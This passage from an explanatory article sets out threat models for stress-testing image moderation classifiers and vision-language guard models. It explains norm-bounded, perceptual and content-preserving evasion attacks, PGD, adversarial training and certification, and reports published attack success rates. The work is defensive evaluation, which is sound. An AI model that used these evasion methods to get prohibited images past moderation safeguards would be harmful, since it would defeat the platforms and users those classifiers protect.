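# Threat models for testing image moderation classifiers: norm-bounded, perceptual and content-preserving attacks

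## What image moderation classifiers do and what a threat model specifies

An image moderation classifier is a machine-learning model that decides whether an image breaks a platform's content rules. Social networks, marketplaces and AI image generators use these models mainly because people upload far more images than human reviewers could check. According to company figures reported by IT-Online, TikTok removed 184.0 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of everything users had uploaded to the platform. Its automated systems removed 178.0 million of those videos.

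Some uploaders alter a prohibited picture so that the classifier misses it. This is an evasion attack, which means altering or creating an input so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. A platform can test its classifier by attacking it first, but the test needs a rule about which alterations count. If every alteration counts, painting the whole picture black is a successful attack, even though it removes the prohibited content. A rule that counts only invisible alterations leaves out the uploader who puts a large sticker over part of the picture. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line, and understanding their disagreement requires knowing what the classifier does and what the attacker wants.

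### From upload to decision

Suppose a platform bans pictures of teapots, and a user uploads a photograph of a red teapot on a kitchen table. The classifier turns the pixels into a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more confidence that the picture breaks the rule. The platform compares the score with a threshold it has chosen. If the score is below the threshold, the photograph appears on the site. Otherwise the platform acts, for example by deleting the photograph, showing it to fewer people or sending it to a human reviewer.

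Scoring content and deciding what to do with it are separate steps. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a second system that picks the action. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Automated systems check content before it goes up, and it becomes visible if they find no violation. If they find a possible violation, they remove the content when confidence is high (mostly in clear-cut areas such as nudity) and otherwise pass it to the company's safety teams. Reviewers also look at user reports, appeals and videos that have drawn many views. A reviewer may therefore still see a picture that got past the classifier at upload, and will recognise what it shows.

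Whether a high score counts as a violation depends on the site's policy. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free classifier for outside developers, gives the example of a single frame from a war film. The classifier scores it 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and flags only the first. Some sites would remove the frame and a film forum would keep it, so OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocking decisions. Reviewers can also use scores to decide which files to open first, as with a Google classifier listed in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*.

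### Trained classifiers, vision-language models and matching

The older way to build a moderation classifier is to train it on labelled examples of prohibited content. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen et al., 2024) tested five such classifiers on about 10,000 images. Four of them add a small decision-making component to CLIP, a general-purpose image model already trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The fifth, NudeNet, was trained from scratch on 160,000 labelled images. These classifiers typically have narrow coverage, and NudeNet covers only sexual content.

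A vision-language model takes both an image and text as input, so a platform can give it a written policy and ask whether the image breaks it. The platform can then change the policy by rewriting the text, without retraining the model. However, the results depend heavily on the wording. When Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision-language model, only to label images safe or unsafe, it reached an F1 score of 0.61 (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations found; 1 is perfect). Adding definitions of the prohibited categories raised the score to 0.68, and telling the model to set aside its own idea of "unsafe" raised it to 0.71. These scores are now out of date, but results probably still depend on wording, so a test result applies only to the particular model and prompt tested.

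Platforms are moving towards this second design. TikTok lists multimodal language models alongside its older vision models. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its newer systems caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and that it switches to them only where they have consistently beaten its existing methods. In Meta's internal tests, AI moderation made 13% fewer errors on average and found 10% more violations, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI uses a multimodal model trained to reason about content policies to check both the images that users supply to its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5, and the finished output.

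The two designs now overlap. OpenAI's moderation classifier is trained for moderation and has a fixed list of categories, but according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, it is built on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

Matching is a different task from classification. A matching system compares each upload with a database of images that people have already judged, usually using hashes, which are short digital fingerprints. It can detect only those images and near copies of them, and it doesn't need to recognize what they show. OpenAI uses both tools against child sexual abuse material, with hash matching for known images and a classifier for images that may be new.

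Matching and classifiers fail in different ways. A new photograph of the same red teapot defeats matching, but the classifier recognizes it easily. Matching gets hard with near copies, which Meta illustrates with a misleading news image. A screenshot of that image with a computer's menu bar across the top is the same violation. A third version looks almost identical, but two changed words make the headline true, so removing it would be a mistake. A tester who reports that an altered image got through therefore has to name the system.

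### Two kinds of error

A false negative is a prohibited image that the classifier passes, and a false positive is a permitted image that it flags. For a given classifier, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

In this example, the imaginary platform receives 100,000 uploads, of which 500 show teapots. The numbers are invented, but the proportion of prohibited pictures is about what TikTok's removals suggest.

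| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teapot pictures flagged | 450 | 300 |
| Teapot pictures missed (false negatives) | 50 | 200 |
| Other pictures flagged (false positives) | 1,990 | 199 |
| Share of flagged pictures that show a teapot | 18% | 60% |

At the lower threshold, the classifier wrongly flags only 2% of permitted pictures, but most of the pictures it flags are permitted because these outnumber teapots by 199 to 1. This is a strong reason to reserve automatic deletion for high scores. The platform could delete pictures that score 0.9 or higher and send those between 0.5 and 0.9 to reviewers. The reviewers would look at 1,941 pictures and find 150 teapots, while another 50 teapots would be published without review.

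Platforms change their thresholds in practice. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). All else being equal, that change would move Meta from the left column towards the right, with fewer wrongful removals and more misses.

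Classifiers also differ in how they trade wrongly flagging safe images against missing harmful ones. On hateful images, Qu and colleagues found that Q16, one of the purpose-trained models, wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe pictures and missed 30.6% of the hateful ones. GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% and missed 14.4%. Comparing only the misses would hide GPT-4V's higher rate of wrong flags.

Published error figures are easy to misread. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Users post hundreds of billions of items in that time, and for every 100 billion the figure would allow up to 100 million mistakes. It does not measure what share of removals were wrong. For misses, Meta publishes prevalence, its estimate of how much of what people view breaks the rules, which was 0.15% to 0.16% for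 violent and graphic content on Facebook. On Instagram, the figure for adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. Classifiers are scored against human judgements, which can change.

EU law requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. An overall error rate combines failures caused by deliberate evasion with ordinary mistakes. A classifier could do well on ordinary uploads and still fail nearly every time someone tries to fool it. Measuring its resistance to evasion requires a separate test with an explicitly defined attacker.

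### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. For an evasion test, it should cover the attacker's goal and knowledge, the starting image, the number of attempts, whether the attacker or the defender moves first, and the permitted changes to the image. If it omits any of these, two testers can report very different results for the same classifier and both be correct.

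**Goal.** Attack research usually distinguishes targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the wrong label, from untargeted ones, where any wrong label will do. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines both. Moderation evasion fits neither exactly. The uploader wants the teapot image accepted and seldom cares whether the classifier labels it a vase or a kettle, but some wrong labels don't help. If the platform bans both teapots and knives, a teapot misclassified as a knife is still removed.

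The goal is also one-sided, because an evader wants prohibited images to pass and gains nothing when the classifier flags a harmless one. Somebody might want a rival's harmless images removed, but that calls for a different test. General robustness figures often ignore this distinction. Qu and colleagues attacked random samples of the images that each classifier had labelled correctly, including safe ones, and pushed each image towards the opposite label. Their robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, therefore falls when safe images are flagged as well as when prohibited images pass. A moderation team would do better to compute the figure on prohibited images alone.

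What counts as a successful attack also depends on the pipeline. Under the two-threshold scheme above, an alteration that lowers the teapot picture's score from 0.97 to 0.70 prevents automatic deletion, but the picture then goes to a reviewer, who deletes it. To succeed, the attack must lower the score below 0.5 while leaving a picture that people would still judge to break the rule.

**Knowledge.** Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. Few uploaders know this much, but testing white-box attacks shows the worst case. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues found that a standard white-box attack using only very small pixel changes left each of the five purpose-trained classifiers correct on at most 0.3% of the images it had previously classified correctly. They could not run the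 same attack on GPT-4V because it requires the model's gradients (the numbers that show how each pixel affects the output), which OpenAI does not release. The missing result is not evidence that GPT-4V would have resisted the attack.

In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the classifier's internals and may only be able to submit images and see the results. It matters how much information the system returns. A developer who uses OpenAI's moderation tool sees a score for each category, which shows whether a change helped slightly. Someone posting to TikTok learns whether the post stayed up and, if it didn't, why it was removed. An attacker who can't query the classifier at all can still build an attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. This sometimes works because different models learn similar decision boundaries. In a gray-box attack, the attacker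 has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Gray-box attacks are important in moderation because many classifiers build on a public model such as CLIP.

**Starting image.** An attacker may need to post one particular photograph, or any picture of a teapot may do. Posting a particular photograph is much harder, and if it is already in a database, the attacker also has to evade matching. If any teapot picture will do, the attacker may not need to alter one. A classifier that misses 10% of teapot pictures would miss at least one of ten different, unaltered ones about 65% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. The tester should also check that the classifier catches the starting image before any attack. OpenAI's classifier handles hate and harassment in text only, and gives a score of 0 in those categories to a picture sent without text. If a hateful picture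 passes for this reason, the result shows a gap in coverage but doesn't measure robustness.

A test should limit how many queries the attacker can make, and preferably report results at several limits. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for a program that calls a moderation service, but a person who makes that many attempts on TikTok risks losing their account, because TikTok bans accounts that repeatedly break its rules or try to get round enforcement.

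A threat model specifies who moves first. If the platform fixes its classifier and the attacker then designs an attack around it, the attack is adaptive. Defences that seem sound against older attacks often fail against adaptive ones; Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that broke 13 such defences. In practice, both sides keep changing their methods. OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously and warns that developers may have to recalibrate policies that rely on its scores. Testing the current classifier on altered images made last year is useful, but it tends to overestimate how well the classifier withstands current attacks.

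Researchers differ on how an attacker may change an image, and they mainly use three kinds of limit. A norm-bounded attack must keep the change in pixel values within a fixed limit, so each pixel in a photograph of a red teapot might change by a few barely visible brightness steps. A perceptual attack must instead stay within a limit on perceptual distance, which is meant to measure how different two images look to people. A common choice is LPIPS, which a neural network computes. Under this limit, the photograph might shift a little to one side or take on a slightly warmer tint. A content-preserving attack may change the photograph as visibly as the attacker likes, as long as people still recognise a teapot. For example, the attacker could put a sticker over the spout or redraw the whole scene in pencil.

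*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) reports that real uploaders use methods such as laying harmless pictures or patterns over prohibited images, and describes these as a more common threat than norm-bounded attacks.

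## The case for tests with norm-bounded changes

Visible methods may be the more common threat to platforms, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that most research on attacking image classifiers has kept to norm-bounded changes. Habit probably explains some of this. The better reason is that limiting how much pixel values can change replaces the vague question of whether somebody can fool the classifier with one that a tester can answer with a number, and sometimes with a proof.

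### The size of a change

To a computer, a colour photograph is a list of numbers, three for each pixel: one each for red, green and blue. Most image files use whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1. A change to the photograph is then a second list, δ, with one entry for each value, and the p-norm gives its size:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

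With p = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, so for p = infinity the norm is the size of the largest single change. The formula doesn't work for p = 0, so researchers count the values that changed instead. The tester chooses a norm and a budget, epsilon, and the norm ball is the set of all images within a distance of epsilon from the original.

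At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the photograph of the red teapot has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Under an infinity-norm budget of 4/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. If every value changes by the full amount, the change has a 2-norm of √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1.

A 2-norm budget of 6.1 would still let the attacker turn 12 black pixels white and change nothing else in the photograph, which the infinity-norm budget forbids. A budget therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the norm, and is hard to interpret without knowing the image size.

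### Searching the ball

The attacker looks for the change within the budget that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label and f the classifier, with parameters θ. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. For a prohibited image, a common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the score. A teapot picture that scores 0.97 has a loss of 0.03. Its score falls below the imaginary platform's lower threshold of 0.5 once the loss passes 0.69.

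Nobody can try every image in the ball. With nine permitted settings for each value, the ball around the teapot photograph can hold 9 to the power of 150,528 images, a number with more than 143,000 digits. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches the ball by following the slope of the loss. The tester computes how a tiny change in each value would affect the loss, then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If this takes a value outside the budget, the projection step returns it to the nearest permitted setting. For example, a value that may fall no lower than 116 goes back to 116 if the tester's step takes it to 115. The tester repeats this process, often up to 100 times.

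Gradient descent finds norm-bounded changes automatically, so the tester needs no ideas about particular objects. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, security researcher Nicholas Carlini says gradient descent is basically the only way to generate adversarial examples, the researchers' term for such altered inputs.

PGD finds a high point of the loss, but not necessarily the highest. A change that causes a misclassification proves that the classifier can fail, but when PGD finds none, a better search might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

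### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training process. Ordinary training adjusts θ to make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training makes the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \Big]$$

The inner part is the same problem the attacker solves. For each batch of images, the trainer attacks the current model, keeps the correct labels and updates the model on the altered images. This takes a lot of computing, which makes the method hard to scale up, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four classifiers trained with three PGD steps and a budget of 4/255. Each step needs another forward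 and backward pass through the network, so training with three steps takes roughly four times as much computing as ordinary training.

Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with undefended ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than undefended models of the same design. One of the 30 robust ImageNet models was slightly more accurate than its counterpart, so the loss isn't inevitable. A moderation classifier with only two labels might lose less accuracy, but because ordinary uploads vastly outnumber attacked ones, even a small loss would mean many more wrongful flags or missed violations.

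### AutoAttack and the current scores

A defence can look strong because the tester attacked it badly. The usual remedy is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, some using the model's gradients and some not, and has no settings for the tester to tune. *RobustBench* reports that a large study with AutoAttack found more failures than almost all the original robustness evaluations. AutoAttack can find more failures than even a long PGD attack. Reznik and colleagues report that, on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255, their weakest classifier kept 46.5% robust accuracy against 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% against AutoAttack. Their strongest kept 63.9% and 62.3% respectively.

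RobustBench is also a public leaderboard of models tested with AutoAttack. The table gives its best infinity-norm scores, with the ImageNet row taken from Bunzel. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 and 100 categories, respectively.

| Images and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
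| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

An undefended CIFAR-10 model on the same leaderboard gets 94.78% of unaltered pictures right and 0% under attack. The model that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018, an early success for adversarial training, gets 44.04% right under attack. Defenses have made real progress, but the best model still fails on more than a quarter of the pictures. Progress has also stalled, at least on the leaderboard, where Bunzel found no model newer than 2024. Rando and colleagues say the field has turned its attention to language models while the older problem remains largely unsolved.

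AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. RobustBench therefore ranks each model by its lowest recorded robust accuracy, including results from adaptive attacks. This lowered one CIFAR-10 model's score from 71.28% to 64.20%. Another, which uses a method called MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and would have led the table, but an attack designed for it reduced the score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lowered a MeanSparse model's score from 44.78% to 42.25%. The top ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, and Bunzel's figure of 62.12% for it is probably a little high because it comes from AutoAttack alone.

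### Replacing the search with a proof

Certification avoids the problem of weak attacks because it proves that the classifier gives every image in the ball the same label. One family of methods computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit could take for any image in the ball. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, the classifier labels every image in the ball correctly.

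One small CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has a proof of this kind for 32.24% of the test pictures at 8/255, and it still classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures, so the tester knows it to within half a percentage point. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Such bounds tend to be loose in large networks, and training a network to keep them tight lowers its accuracy.

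The RobustBench documentation cites a different method, published by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues in 2019, as an example of a provable guarantee. The classifier looks at many copies of the image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If the correct answer wins with probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change with a 2-norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. (The tester estimates p by sampling, so the guarantee comes with a stated statistical confidence.)

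With σ = 0.5, which adds heavy grain, and p = 0.9, the protected radius is 0.64. The corners of the 4/255 ball around the teapot photograph are 6.1 away, almost ten times as far, so a proof for a radius that seems large in one norm can cover very little of the ball in another.

### What a failure inside the ball proves

The strongest argument for norm-bounded tests is that they don't depend on opinion, since anyone can calculate whether an altered image is inside the norm ball. Two laboratories that attack the same model with the same budget can compare their results, and a defender can try to prove a robustness guarantee. Each altered image also keeps the label of its original, so nobody has to look at it. This is a considerable advantage for a moderation team, which would otherwise need people to judge thousands of altered pictures of abuse.

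Rando and colleagues show that tests of attacks on language models lack these advantages. Almost any input is allowed, and an attack succeeds if the output is harmful, which is partly subjective. Testers often use another language model to judge the output, but that model makes mistakes too, and the attack may also fool it.

A classifier must resist changes inside the ball to resist evasion in general, even though evaders don't have to respect the limit. Suppose every image in the ball around the teapot photograph still shows a teapot, and a tester finds one that the classifier passes. Any threat model that permits the whole ball and more also permits this image, so the classifier fails there too. More generally, if the ball B lies inside a larger set T, robust accuracy over T can't be higher than robust accuracy over B. Rando and colleagues call resistance inside the ball "necessary but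 not sufficient".

The argument holds only if the changed images keep their labels. At 4/255 they almost certainly do, but at 128/255 not all of them do, because a plain mid-grey rectangle lies within 128 levels of every possible image. The ball around the teapot photograph then contains a picture with no teapot, which a classifier is right to pass. With a large budget, a person therefore has to judge whether the images keep their labels, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

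A failure inside the norm ball applies to another threat model only if that threat model allows every change in the ball, and many that matter for moderation don't. For example, if a platform worries about people who add stickers and filters in a phone app, its threat model doesn't include precise adjustments to 150,528 separate values, so the failure doesn't apply. Similarly, a white-box failure shows that some image fools the classifier, but not that someone with ten attempts and no access to the model would find it.

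Passing a norm-bounded test proves nothing about images outside the norm ball. A sticker on a teapot can change thousands of pixel values by 100 levels or more, while a guarantee at 4/255 covers changes of at most 4 levels per value. How closely pixel norms match human vision is a separate question.

Reznik and colleagues looked for failures of this kind in robust classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of their four classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched the people's choices about half the time, but the design largely guarantees this result because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with whichever label a person picks. Results from 17 other robust classifiers, which had no part in making the pictures, are better evidence. They matched 67.3% of people's choices on average,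 while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. All 17 scored well inside the ball but still classified pictures outside it noticeably differently from people.

### A research problem in its own right

Some researchers defend testing with small changes without claiming that attackers use them. In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, Catherine Olsson, writing as catherio (2019), finds most of the usual reasons for worrying about adversarial examples "overly literal" but thinks the examples are well worth studying. Olsson treats them as a proof of concept, which shows that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on its classifier never making an obvious mistake, because the examples are so easy to find.

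Carlini makes much the same point about a well-known demonstration in which a small change made a classifier label a cat as guacamole. The demonstration points to something fundamental about how these models behave, even though nobody is going to do this in earnest. In slides from 2021, Carlini says the purpose of research on defences is to learn something new, and cares less whether a particular defence is robust.

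Rando and colleagues also argue that if researchers can't make progress on a small problem with exact rules, they have little hope of making progress on a larger one with vague rules. They also report the opposing view, that the newer problems are messier because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real security.

I find little conflict between these positions once the purpose is clear. Rando and colleagues ask authors to state whether they are studying real vulnerabilities or advancing scientific understanding.

 

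A platform tests its classifier to measure how well it resists evasion. Carlini's slides list content filtering among the real systems that deserve study, where an attacker has limited queries and does not know the model or how it processes images. The argument from basic science justifies research on small changes, but it does not justify using a norm-bounded score as the platform's measure of resistance to evasion.

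### Results for moderation classifiers

Qu and colleagues applied these attacks to moderation classifiers in 2024, and their figures are now out of date. Their images cover 11 categories of unsafe content, from hate and violence to spam. They tested the five purpose-trained classifiers and two open vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They also tested GPT-4V but couldn't attack it. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.01 (the infinity norm), about two and a half brightness levels out of 255, and ran for at most 100 steps.

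They attacked three samples of 500 images for each classifier. The table shows the share of real-world images that four of the classifiers still got right after each attack. FGSM changes the image in one step, and DeepFool searches for a small change that makes the classifier wrong.

| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Reported average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% | 29.9% |
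| Q16 | 100% | 49.7% | 0.2% | 17.0% | 41.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% | 56.3% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% | 72.5% |

The averages are misleading because they include random noise, which has little effect on any classifier. NudeNet averages 29.9% even though PGD fooled it every time. An attacker would use whichever method works best. The share of images on which every attack fails can't exceed the lowest number in the row, which is 45.8% for LLaVA.

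Even that result may overstate the robustness of the vision-language models. They answer in words, so Qu and colleagues had to push each model towards a chosen phrase and use a second model to decide whether the reply meant safe or unsafe. This is harder than lowering a single score, so the search is more likely to miss failures that exist. LLaVA also uses CLIP to encode images, as do four of the purpose-trained classifiers that PGD defeated almost completely.

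After fine-tuning on the study's own labelled images, which included no attacked images, LLaVA had 92.6% robust accuracy against PGD and 93.6% against DeepFool on held-out images. Such a large gain without adversarial training may be real, but a weak attack would produce the same numbers. Only a test with an adaptive attack could show which explanation is correct.

*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) reports Meta's test of its own moderation model, which can judge either the user's prompt or the assistant's reply in conversations that include images. The test used white-box PGD on 100 harmful conversations and counted only harmful content that the model classified as safe, the only error that matters for evasion.

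Without an attack, the model missed 21% of harmful prompts. It missed 70% with an attack budget of 8/255, and 82% at 128/255 and 255/255. When it judged replies, it missed 6% without an attack, 22% at 8/255 and 27% at the larger budgets. Chi and colleagues attribute the better result on replies to the model's reliance on the reply's text, which the attacker's image doesn't change. That helps a chatbot, but not a platform whose users upload pictures with no text.

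The largest budget allows any image, yet the model still caught 18% of the prompts. In a test on images alone, this would be a sign that the attack was too weak, but here the prompt's text may have revealed the harm. Chi and colleagues recommend adversarial training to improve robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls this advice interesting for a model that Meta designed as a drop-in safeguard.

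Small changes can also make guard models flag harmless images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) used changes bounded at 8/255 to make four open vision-language guard models, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, wrongly flag 70% to 81% of harmless images. But images altered to fool one model fooled the others less than 4% of the time.

These studies can't be used to rank moderators, because they calculate their rates differently. Qu and colleagues include only images that the classifier got right before the attack, while Chi and colleagues include all the harmful conversations. By Qu and colleagues' method, Llama Guard 3 Vision still caught about 38% of the harmful prompts it had caught before the attack (30 out of 79). The budgets also differ more than they seem to. Llama Guard 3 Vision rescales an image into four tiles of 560 by 560 pixels, or about 3.8 million values.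 Changing each value by 8/255 gives a 2-norm of about 61, compared with 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 picture. To compare two moderators, a team would have to attack both with the same prohibited images, at the same size and budget, and count the misses in the same way.

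## The case for a learned perceptual distance

Suppose somebody trims two pixels from each side of the teapot photograph and stretches the result back to the old size. Few people would notice, but some pixel values at edges and in patterns would change by far more than 4 levels, putting the new picture well outside the 4/255 norm ball. A classifier proven robust across the whole ball could still misclassify the new picture.

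One remedy is to replace the norm ball with the set of images that people can't tell from the original. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, define this set using the true perceptual distance d\*, which is how different two images appear to people, and a perceptibility threshold ε\*. The attacker may use any altered image x̃ for which

$$d^*(x, \tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon^*$$

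The threshold can differ from one original to the next. The definition's main attraction is that it isn't limited to specific kinds of change, such as noise, cropping or colour. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that hardening a classifier against one kind of change assumes the attacker will use that kind. Training against several kinds at once usually weakens the protection against each, and nobody can list every kind in advance.

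However, only people can measure d\*, and a tester can't ask someone to judge each of the hundreds of slightly different images an attack tries. The tester needs a formula that roughly matches people's judgments.

### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang and colleagues published in 2004, is an early formula of this kind that researchers still use. It compares two images one small window at a time. If the windows have means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_xy, their similarity is

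$$\text{SSIM} = B \times S, \qquad B = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1}, \qquad S = \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + c_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2}$$

where B compares the brightness of the two windows, S compares their contrast and pattern, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the result stable in dark or flat areas. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

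Take a window from the plain wall behind the teapot, with a mean of 120 and a variance of 4. Brightening every pixel by 4 levels leaves the score above 0.999. Moving each pixel up or down by 4 levels at random lowers it to about 0.81. The same random change in a patterned tablecloth with a variance of 400 gives about 0.98. All three changes have the same infinity norm, but people see noise more easily on a plain surface than on a busy one, and SSIM reflects this. (Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, use the same effect to give each pixel its own limit.)

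In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) say they were the first to measure adversarial examples with SSIM and with LPIPS, a learned distance. They wanted to search the "perceptual ball" around an image and approximated it by combining small changes of different kinds. One kind adds noise to the pixel values. Another, called a flow, gives each pixel the colour of a nearby point, which bends the picture slightly.

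They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that they had trained on noise and flow together:

| Noise limit (levels) | Flow limit (pixels) | Accuracy under attack | Mean LPIPS × 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0 | 36.09% | 2.83 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.81% | 2.63 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.30% | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 22.03% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.74% | 4.13 |

Allowing a little flow made the noise attack stronger and also reduced the measured distance from the original. SSIM showed the same pattern. In another test, the attacker tried to minimize LPIPS itself while still fooling a noise-trained classifier every time. Adding flow to the noise reduced the distance needed by about a third. A tester who allows only noise therefore misses images that are better at fooling the classifier and, by these measures, look more like the original.

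In the experiments in the table, Jordan and colleagues still limited each kind of change separately and measured LPIPS afterwards. Laidlaw and colleagues limited the learned distance directly.

### How LPIPS measures a difference

Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) in 2018, after finding that a network trained to classify photographs also provides a good measure of how similar two images look to people. Each layer of such a network turns the image into a grid, with a list of numbers at every position, one per channel. These numbers, called activations, record how strongly various features appear at that position.

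Laidlaw and colleagues calculate the distance between two images as follows:

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at several layers. They use five layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.
2. At each grid position, divide the list of channel values by its 2-norm, so that the list has length 1.
3. Divide everything in a layer by √(wh), where w and h are the width and height of its grid. Otherwise layers with large grids would dominate.
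4. Join the results from all layers into one long list, φ(x).
5. Take the 2-norm of the difference between the two lists.

In symbols, with ĝ for the activations after step 2 and L for the number of layers:

$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}}, \dots, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right), \qquad d(x_1,x_2) = \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Imagine a network with a single layer, two grid positions and two channels:

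| Position | Original | After step 2 | Altered | After step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 2) | (0.6, 0.8) |

At position 1 both activations have doubled, but their proportions are the same, so this position adds nothing to the distance. At position 2 a new feature has appeared. The difference there is (0.6, −0.2). Dividing by √2 gives (0.42, −0.14), which has a 2-norm of about 0.45. Real activations at these AlexNet layers are never negative, so the largest possible distance across five layers is √10, or about 3.2.

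Published LPIPS values aren't all on this scale. Zhang and colleagues learned a weight for each channel from human judgements, and Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out. The standard distance is also squared, as the definition in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) shows. The toy distance of 0.45 becomes 0.20 when squared. A limit of 0.5 in Laidlaw and colleagues' work therefore can't be compared directly with an LPIPS of 0.5 elsewhere. Image size also affects the values. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* shrinks pictures to 64 by 64 pixels before measuring the distance, so its values describe differences at that resolution.

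Recent measurements give a sense of scale for LPIPS values. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), an attack with an infinity-norm budget of 8/255 produced a mean LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for resaving the picture as a nearly lossless JPEG and 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop and resize. The attack and the crop are therefore changes of about the same size by LPIPS, though the crop is the larger change by SSIM. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has a mean LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255.

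### The neural perceptual threat model and its attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues call their rule the neural perceptual threat model. An attack succeeds if the classifier f gives the altered image a wrong label and the learned distance stays within a budget:

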